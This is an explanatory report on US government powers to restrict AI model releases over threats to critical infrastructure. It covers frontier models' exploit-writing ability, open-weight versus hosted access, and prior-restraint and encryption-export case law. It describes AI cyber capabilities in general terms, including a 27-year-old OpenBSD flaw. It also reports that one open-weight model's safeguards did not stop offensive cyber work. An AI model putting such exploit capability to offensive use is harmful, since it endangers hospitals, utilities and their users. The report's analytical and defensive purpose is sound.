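# Government intervention in AI model releases over threats to critical infrastructure: precedents and legal limits

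## Why AI releases became a critical-infrastructure question, and what governments can restrict

A government intervenes in an AI model release when it stops, delays, narrows or reverses a developer's decision to let people use a model. The US government took several such steps in 2026, mainly because of computer security. Frontier models, those among the most capable at the time, had become good enough at breaking into software that officials feared for power grids, water systems, hospitals and banks. The steps ranged from a private objection to an order that led one company to switch off two models for all its customers.

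Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, and the definition is now in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e). It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" that are "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would cripple the country's security, its economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these. The definition depends on the consequences of failure, so a computer network can qualify as easily as a dam. The findings in the same section mention telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transport, and hospitals fit under the definition's reference to public health.

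The section declares a policy that disruptions to critical infrastructure should be rare and brief, sets up a federal centre to model them, and calls for partnership with private companies. It does not allow officials to stop anyone from publishing or selling software, so a government that invokes critical infrastructure to hold back a model needs a legal power from another source.

### How a software flaw closes an emergency department

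The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread with the help of a leaked exploit, IBTimes UK reported. The US National Security Agency had the exploit, a working method of using a flaw in Windows to get into a machine, before it leaked. NHS Digital, the technology body of the English health service, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling hospitals to install a fix for the flaw, but many had not.

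On 12 May, WannaCry, a ransomware program that locks computers until the owner pays, hit more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. WannaCry locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 were not infected but still had disruption, for example because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution and used pen and paper instead. Five trusts had to divert emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. The attackers had not specifically targeted the health service, and the disruption would have been worse if a researcher had not triggered a kill switch that evening.

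Utilities also run on shared software, and they do not always know what they have installed. Curl, a free data-transfer program, runs in phones, cars and servers almost everywhere. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), recounts a meeting with a very large US power company whose scanner had found an outdated curl file in a Windows system folder. The file had publicly known flaws, and the company asked for an upgrade. Stenberg had to refuse because another application had put the file there, and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

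### Why the same skill serves attackers and defenders

Defenders and attackers read the same code and run the same experiments to find a vulnerability, and their work differs only after they find it. Defenders can also use a working exploit to confirm that a reported flaw is real and judge how urgently it needs a fix.

Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, did not train Claude Mythos Preview to attack software, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. So a regulator has no separate hacking component to ban. A developer can add safeguards that block dangerous requests, but these also hinder security staff who make such requests for legitimate reasons.

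A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues had the model write exploits for known flaws, given only each flaw's public catalogue number and the identifier of the code change that fixed it. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to write each exploit. The NHS had roughly two months between the first alert and WannaCry but did not patch its systems in time. If an attacker had such a model, hospitals might have far less time to patch.

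Whether attackers or defenders gain more overall probably depends on timing. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. They expect the same outcome for language models in the long run, but attackers could gain the advantage first if developers release models carelessly. The case for controlling releases rests entirely on the risk during that early period.

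### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to those who could fix them), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

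Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview and the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write working exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox 147 browser that runs web pages' code. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway on 29 more. The target was a test copy without the browser's sandbox, the outer layer that confines a hijacked page, so these were not complete attacks on an ordinary user. In another test, across about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6's most severe result was a single crash in the middle of the severity scale.

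One finding bears directly on infrastructure because it affects OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that many firewalls run on. When another computer acknowledged receiving a range of data, OpenBSD checked where the range ended but not where it began, and this flaw had been there for 27 years. An attacker could name a starting point about two billion positions away, causing an arithmetic overflow that made the machine write to a nonexistent address and crash. Anyone able to connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly. The search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model for an exploit one evening and had a working one by morning.

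Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports so that it could later prove it had them at the time.

Anthropic gave the model to defenders under the name Project Glasswing instead of launching it publicly. Eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on June 2. By October the company was offering vetted security professionals three tiers of access to its newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1.

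### How far the claims hold up

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence that equipment at power and water companies is safe from it. The version that Glasswing partners received later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

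Neither simulation had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Many hospitals were not well defended in 2017. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the WannaCry attack, and none had passed.

The best-known sceptic is Stenberg. Someone with access ran Mythos Preview over curl's 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that the model found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools had. Those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, which left Mythos Preview less to find. But Stenberg disputes that Mythos Preview is unique, and he thinks all modern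 models are good at this work. By late May, curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate.

Fort made a similar point in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, writing for AISLE, a security company with a competing system. When given only the relevant piece of code, all eight small, cheap models tested found a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system. The test is limited evidence because finding the right piece of code is much of the job, as Fort acknowledges. In addition, when AISLE later showed six of the models the repaired version, only one reliably recognised it as safe.

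In June, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper separates finding flaws from exploiting them, which resolves most of the disagreement. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, since Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free usage and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs for the same money. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name exploit development as a primary reason for the limited release. A restriction on one model is easier to defend on that ground than on flaw-finding, which many models can already do.

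Repairs lagged behind discovery. The May update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws across its partners' software. Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

### Weights and hosted access

Whether a government can undo a release depends on whether the developer has handed over the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer can refuse a customer, filter requests or shut the service down. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview through private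 channels shortly after its limited release. Anthropic could block that kind of access, but it could not have recovered the weights if someone had copied them.

An open-weight release puts that file on the internet for anyone to download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, under a licence that permits use, modification and distribution. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested the model shortly before, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model completed a simulated network attack, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. Ordering Moonshot to withdraw the model now would not remove the copies already downloaded. Governments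 still have some leverage over who runs those copies, because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs expensive hardware, and many users will rent it from hosting companies that governments can locate.

Restricting a hosted model therefore gains time, but how much is disputed. In July the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to five months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. It cautioned that this did not predict how soon they would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open-weight models has already made the debate over Mythos irrelevant. In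 *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the browser maker Mozilla, grants that a restriction can gain time but objects that it also takes the tool away from defenders. He points out that Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in a single Firefox release with Mythos Preview's help. A few months are useful if defenders keep their access and use the time to patch, but an order that cuts off both attackers and defenders wastes much of that time.

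### Where a government can act, and with what

There are four points at which a state can step in, and open weights change what it can achieve at most of them.

| Point | What the government does | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Tests the model, or makes the developer wait for approval | Can delay the launch or change its terms | Last chance to keep the weights from spreading |
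| Access | Limits which organisations or nationalities may use the model | The developer can enforce it account by account | Nobody can enforce it once the files are public |
| Recall | Orders the developer to withdraw a model already in use | The developer can cut everyone off | Existing copies keep working |
| Purchase and use | Bars agencies, contractors or others from the model | Binds the customer | Binds the customer, though private use is hard to detect |

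By mid-June 2026 Washington had turned to all four. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* traces the fastest stretch, which began with a June 2 executive order setting up a voluntary framework for federal review. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive against foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, so what was formally a limit on access became a recall in practice.

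The instruments differ in who can use them and how fast. A statute can bind every developer, but a legislature has to pass it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory third-party testing two days before the June directive arrived. Imposing that duty on developers generally would ordinarily require an act of Congress. An executive order mainly directs federal agencies and can bind a private company only under an existing statutory or constitutional power.

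A licence requirement makes a transaction unlawful without an agency's permission. Export controls work this way, and officials can use them against one company within a day if the underlying statute covers what the company is doing. Procurement rules rely on the government's position as a customer. The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic is an example. Such rules can cost a developer a lot of money without making it illegal to offer the model to the public.

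An informal request needs no legal authority. White House officials told Anthropic in the spring that they opposed giving Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations. A company may comply because it wants the government's business or expects a harsher measure if it refuses. If it complies, there may be no order for a judge to review.

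## When US courts will stop publication: the Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb article

A developer that receives a formal order can argue in court that it is a prior restraint, meaning that it stops speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. US courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. It is still unclear whether that protection covers the release of an AI model. If it does, the best guides to how courts would treat such an order are two cases from the 1970s, one about a secret history of the Vietnam War and one about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

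### Near v. Minnesota and the troopship exception

The doctrine dates from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a county attorney used it against the *Saturday Press* of Minneapolis. The paper had attacked the police chief, who had already kept it off the newsstands, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota*. To avoid suppression, a publisher had to prove that his charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives. If he resumed publication after an injunction, he risked jail for contempt.

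The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the publisher by five votes to four and called the scheme "of the essence of censorship". Officials could still sue for libel after publication. But the Court added that the protection had limits, and that a government at war could surely stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of soldiers. This was an aside, since the case had nothing to do with war, but it has mattered ever since because it is the Court's clearest example of security information that a judge may suppress.

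### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the New York Times began publishing a classified Defense Department study of how the United States made its decisions on Vietnam. After three days the government went to court to stop it. The judge in *United States v. New York Times Company* (1971) first granted a short restraining order without ruling on the merits, then found that the government had not justified a longer one. The Times still could not resume publication during the appeals. The government also sued the Washington Post, which had obtained the study.

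The government argued that the President's powers over foreign affairs and the armed forces entitled it to an injunction whenever publication threatened "grave and irreparable" injury to the public interest. It did not rely on any act of Congress.

The Supreme Court heard *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) on June 26 and ruled for the newspapers four days later, by six votes to three. In a joint opinion of three paragraphs, the Court repeated that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity and found that the government had not overcome it. The Court did not explain what would overcome the presumption, and the justices disagreed about this in their separate opinions.

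Justices Black and Douglas would have allowed no prior restraint on the press at all. Justice Brennan accepted one very narrow exception, for cases where the government proves that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He thought claims that publication "could" or "might" do harm did not justify even a temporary order.

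Justice Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should be kept secret, but he voted against blocking publication because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or the public. Scholars now often quote this as the Supreme Court's test, although only Justice White joined Stewart's opinion.

White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he would not approve an injunction, at least without "express and appropriately limited" authorisation from Congress. Congress had made it a crime to disclose certain defence information, and White said he would readily uphold convictions on facts too weak to justify an injunction. He also doubted that an injunction would work, because many unauthorised people already had access to the documents. Justice Marshall stressed that Congress had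 refused, in 1917 and again in 1957, to pass laws that would have covered the newspapers' conduct, and he thought a court could not make law that Congress had rejected.

The dissenters would have deferred more to the executive. Justice Harlan wanted judges to check only that the subject fell within the President's foreign-relations power and that the responsible cabinet secretary had personally concluded that disclosure would irreparably harm national security. Chief Justice Burger complained that the case had moved so fast that no judge knew all the facts. The three dissenters, White and Marshall would have made a majority of five, so a narrow statute might have changed the result, though neither White nor Marshall said how he would have voted under one.

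### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later the government did have a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, or on the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. Such information is "born secret", so a private citizen who works out a weapon design from library books holds restricted data even without having seen a government document. The Act makes it a crime to disclose the data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation, and it allows the government to seek an injunction. According to Arvin Quist's history of classification, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts, the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes that set up a programme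 to restrict the spread of information.

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy a draft of "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", by the freelance writer Howard Morland, and asked officials to check its accuracy. The department replied that a significant part was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication on March 9 and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26.

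In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the federal district court in western Wisconsin saw a danger that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb. He did not treat the article as a recipe, because building the bomb also takes heavy industry and a team of gifted scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. As an example of a dead end, he pointed to French physicists of the late 1930s who overlooked an elementary feature of the chain reaction, a mistake that other physicists took about a year to notice. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, so the ideas that other countries lacked were evidently hard to find.

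The two sides disagreed about how much was already public. Warren, relying partly on an affidavit from the physicist Hans Bethe, found that some concepts vital to the bomb had never appeared in print. He also thought that Morland had produced something new by skilfully selecting and combining public facts. Scientists for the defence said in affidavits, which the magazine printed as *The United States vs. The Progressive*, that the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript. They suggested that many competent scientists could work it out from public sources.

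Warren based his decision on a "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that the error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war. This reasoning can justify suppressing almost anything if the feared outcome is terrible enough, however unlikely. Warren wrote that the article "could possibly" help another country, the kind of language Brennan had rejected. Yet in his formal findings, Warren stated that publication "will result" in direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It is hard to see how the damage could be immediate when a weapons programme would take years.

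Warren plainly disliked the choice. A scientists' association had urged a settlement and warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, so he offered the parties a panel of five mediators. They did not agree, and he issued the injunction.

The injunction did not keep the information secret for long. In a June 1979 recording (MPR, 1979), Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter with no connection to the magazine had spent a week in public libraries and published an article on thermonuclear weapons. The injunction barred Knoll from telling his audience whether it was accurate. The government dropped the case after another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter giving the sources for the bomb's development (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days,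 according to *The H-Bomb Case*. *The Progressive* ran its article in November (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive Inc*). No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so Warren's reasoning does not bind other judges.

### Why the two cases came out differently

| | Pentagon Papers (1971) | Hydrogen bomb article (1979) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | None authorising an injunction | The Atomic Energy Act covered the data and allowed an injunction |
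| Harm | Damage to diplomacy and defence, mostly stated as a possibility | Faster development of hydrogen bombs by other countries |
| Content | A history of policy decisions, none later than 1968 | Design principles of a weapon |
| Already out? | Partly published, with many copies in circulation | Disputed at the hearing; published elsewhere before any appeal ruling |

Warren called the statute the "most vital difference". He also wrote that the Pentagon Papers had threatened little more than embarrassment, but this misrepresents the 1971 opinions, since Stewart and White both believed that some of the documents should have stayed secret. The hydrogen bomb article did threaten more harm than the Pentagon Papers, but the difference was smaller than Warren claimed, so the statute and the article's technical content explain more of the result.

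Warren also thought the public would lose less if the material withheld was technical. Readers needed the Vietnam study itself to judge what their government had done, but he saw no plausible reason why they needed bomb-construction details to debate nuclear secrecy. Morland disagreed, saying ordinary citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

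The government can bar some inventors from disclosing their inventions without first persuading a judge. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can impose a secrecy order on a patent application if it believes disclosure would be "detrimental to national security". According to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), the inventor then gets no patent and may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order. The order can cover privately funded and owned work. The mildest orders only forbid export, while the strictest amount to full classification.

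Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. By 2025 the total was 6,543, after 102 new orders and 30 removals, according to *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*. Few orders fall on private inventors, who received 18 new ones in fiscal 2025, according to the video *Your patent sucks*. The video also explains that an order lasts a year but agencies can renew it indefinitely, and that inventors who object must petition and appeal within the agency.

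This power is much easier to use than an injunction, but it applies only when someone has filed a patent application. Officials cannot issue an order under it against a developer that puts a model online without seeking a patent.

### Applying the tests to AI models

Mark and Scher distinguish between classifying AI research and licensing the release of models. If the government classified a finding and then sued to stop its publication, that would be a classic prior restraint, and they expect courts to apply Stewart's standard. They suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a template. As they note, no existing law gives an agency the power to classify AI research, so White's objection would apply.

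The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, argues that a model whose output explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating restricted data, even if it pieced the answer together from public sources. The Act does not help a government worried about power grids or hospitals, because its definition of restricted data covers nuclear weapons and materials, not software flaws.

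The government would also have difficulty proving harm. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated any destructive power comparable to the bomb's. The exploit tests that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2026 would give officials more specific evidence, but they measured only what a model could do to test targets. Under Brennan's standard, the government would still have to show that release must lead directly to a disaster, even though attackers would first have to choose a target and get past its defences.

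A licensing system might fare better in court. Mark and Scher classify it as an administrative prior restraint, which courts can accept if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. If judges saw a safety test as a restriction on content, the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which Mark and Scher think is possible. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. Informal arrangements may lack the safeguards that courts require of a licensing system. In *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, the blogger speechmap objects that the terms on which Claude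 Fable 5 returned in July 2026 included no published standard or mechanism for review.

All of this assumes that releasing a model counts as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it usually does not. Morland wrote an article for people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that control what a computer does, and even an expert cannot learn much by reading them. Weights do not become speech just because having them teaches people about the model. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which handing over a padlock is the best way to explain how it works but does not make the padlock speech. Mark and Scher agree that weights are probably unprotected, though they expect courts to follow the encryption cases of the 1990s and protect the algorithms that people write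 to train models.

The difference between a tool and a text also affects how much harm a release can do. Readers of Morland's article still needed factories and physicists to build a bomb. A model that can write a working exploit supplies much of the skill, so the government could argue that releasing it is more dangerous than publishing any description of the same technique.

Rozenshtein sets out some limits to the argument. The government could not justify banning the sale of a video game merely by showing that its machine code is not speech, because a ban would interfere with the players' rights. A ban on a model could likewise interfere with the rights of people who use it to write or learn. He replies that most of them use hosted models and don't need the weights. That answers the objection to a ban on open-weight releases, but not to a shutdown of hosted access like the one in June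 2026. An article in Lawfare interprets the Supreme Court's 2024 *NetChoice* decision, on social media moderation, as a warning to lawmakers who target the creation and distribution of models.

Courts have restrained the release of working files before. Blackman (2020), a lawyer in the litigation over Defense Distributed's files for 3D-printed guns, describes defeating three requests for emergency orders before a fourth court blocked the settlement that would have let the company post the files, which had already leaked online. In the hydrogen bomb case, one letter in another newspaper made the injunction pointless. An order against an AI model could lose its purpose even without a leak, because other developers will probably match the model before long, as the law firm Paul Weiss noted of the Mythos models in a July 2026 column.

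## Export controls on encryption software in the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and it treated posting the code online as exporting it. Several programmers sued, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint like the ban on the hydrogen bomb article. The rulings in their cases and in a later one about copying DVDs are the main US precedents on whether computer code is speech, and lawyers now apply them to AI models.

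### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled exports of encryption under the Arms Export Control Act, which lets the President place "defense articles" on the US Munitions List. The list included tanks, body armour and radar (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996), as well as software capable of keeping information secret.

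Officials wanted to keep reading foreign communications. A State Department official told the courts that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide information from the United States, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could also use it. The government was therefore restricting a tool that mostly keeps intruders out. Judge Betty Fletcher noted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that encryption could protect the credit card and bank account numbers that people put at risk whenever they sent them electronically. In 2026, by contrast, the government worried that AI models help intruders get in.

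In December 1996 President Clinton moved control over exports of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Encryption was no longer formally a munition, but the new rules were still strict. Anyone who put encryption code on a website needed a licence unless they took adequate precautions to stop people abroad from downloading it. Giving the code to a foreign national inside the United States also counted as an export. Commerce exempted most other software that was already public, came from basic research or was available from foreign sources, but not encryption software.

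Officials decided each application by asking whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department, which only had to answer "within a reasonable time". The applicant could not ask a court to review the final decision.

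### PGP and the printed book

In 1991, software developer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years for possible illegal export and dropped the matter in early 1996 without charging him. Zimmermann gave declarations in Karn's and Bernstein's lawsuits, and Bernstein used the investigation as evidence that the export rules were suppressing publication.

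In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book. Anyone who bought the book could scan or type the code into a computer and get a working program. The export rules did not cover printed code, so people could export the book but not a disk containing the same code. In 1996 the Commerce Department kept the exemption for print but reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

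### Karn: a judge defers to the President

Philip Karn challenged the State Department's different treatment of printed and electronic source code. In February 1994 he asked the department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with encryption source code in its fifth part. The department replied that the book was outside its control. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a defence article. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times and sued in September 1995.

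Richey, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled for the government the following March. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision to treat an item as a defence article, so Karn could rely only on the Constitution. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code. But he found that the government was restricting the code to protect intelligence-gathering, not because of any ideas in it, so the rule was "content-neutral". He therefore applied the more lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, a rule within the government's powers is valid if it furthers an important interest and restricts speech no more than that interest requires.

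Karn objected that foreigners could already get the same algorithms from the book or the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's judgement, which he would not examine. He also thought it rational to treat the two formats differently, because Karn admitted that using the code from the book took more time and effort.

The ruling never bound other courts, and it did not last long in Karn's case. According to a later government brief in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the policy changed while Karn was appealing, and the appeals court sent the case back in 1997. Richey's refusal to consider foreign availability could still help the government in a dispute about AI. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls on capabilities that adversaries cannot get elsewhere from controls on any sensitive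 capability, however common. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that other models already had the capabilities that worried officials in its own model. A judge who followed Richey would leave the question of whether those capabilities were available elsewhere to the President.

### Bernstein: the licence as a prior restraint

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The munitions rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, since programmers could easily build encryption from a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. He described Snuffle in an academic paper, in source code and later in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. After he sued, the department said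 the paper had never been restricted.

Judge Marilyn Patel of the federal district court in northern California ruled for Bernstein, first against the State Department's rules and then, in August 1997, against the Commerce Department's. On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in a 2–1 decision.

Fletcher, writing for the majority, first had to decide whether source code was expression. Cryptographers had testified that they used it to explain their methods precisely, and the government did not seriously dispute this. The government argued that source code, unlike a recipe, can control a machine without telling the user anything. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program, a compiler, translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes. More importantly, she did not accept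 that speech loses its protection because it also performs a function.

Fletcher then considered the licence, which officials could refuse for almost any reason related to security or foreign policy. She applied the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Any restraint must be brief and for a fixed period, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules failed the first two requirements, so she did not decide whether the third applied.

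The government never argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security. The majority therefore did not have to weigh security against speech, and it ruled mostly on procedure. A licensing system with clear criteria, deadlines and access to a court might have survived. Fletcher also stressed that much software is not expressive, and she left open whether object code is expressive.

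Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He considered source code "more like conduct than speech", because most people want encryption code for protecting their messages and have no interest in discussing it. He accepted that Bernstein might have a good claim about his own academic work, but would not have let him challenge the rules on everyone's behalf. Judge Bright joined the majority but found some merit in the dissent, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

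On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Hug announced that a larger panel would rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) and withdrew the May opinion. A withdrawn opinion is not binding, even in the Ninth Circuit. People who cite *Bernstein* as establishing that code is speech are relying on Judge Patel's district court rulings or on reasoning from the withdrawn opinion.

### Junger, and how the dispute ended

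Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled code. A district judge ruled against him, reasoning that people overwhelmingly export such code for its function rather than to communicate ideas.

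The Sixth Circuit reversed this ruling in April 2000, holding in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. Chief Judge Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The holding still binds federal courts in the circuit's four states, Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

In Martin's view, what the code does affects how far the government may regulate it, not whether it is speech. The government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them directly and materially. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh speech, but the evidence so far did not settle whether it did here. He required more of officials than Richey did, and his standard probably suits an AI case better for both sides. The government could present tests of what a model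 can do, and the developer could argue that holding back one model would not make hospitals or power companies safer.

The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the licensing system was valid, because Commerce had relaxed it in January 2000. Programmers could now generally publish open-source encryption code online after notifying the government, without waiting for a licence. The court sent Junger's case back to the district judge to consider the new rules, and the Ninth Circuit did the same with Bernstein's a week later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein amended his complaint to argue that the rules were still too burdensome, and the district court was still dealing with the case in July 2003. The case produced no new appeals ruling.

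The government changed the rules twice while appeals were pending, and both times the courts sent cases back without a final answer. Programmers got most of what they wanted, but no appeals court ruling against the licensing system survived. Hoefer writes that the policy debates after these suits established that the government can control intangible code. That is a fair description of export practice, but the constitutional question remained unresolved.

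The cases also show why a developer under an export order would probably rely on the Constitution. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) observed that courts almost never review export decisions, and that claiming a violation of a constitutional right was about the only way to get a court to review one.

### Corley: what code does

The clearest ruling on the difference between code as expression and code as function came from a case about DVD encryption. Studios encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. The program DeCSS removed the encryption, which let people copy the films and send them around the world. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans trafficking in such tools, and District Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS and knowingly linking to sites that offered it.

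In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the order. It agreed that code can be speech, because a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel and a programmer can learn from reading a program. But unlike a blueprint, which has no effect until a person understands it and acts on it, a program can run at the click of a mouse. The court therefore treated DeCSS as partly speech and partly functional.

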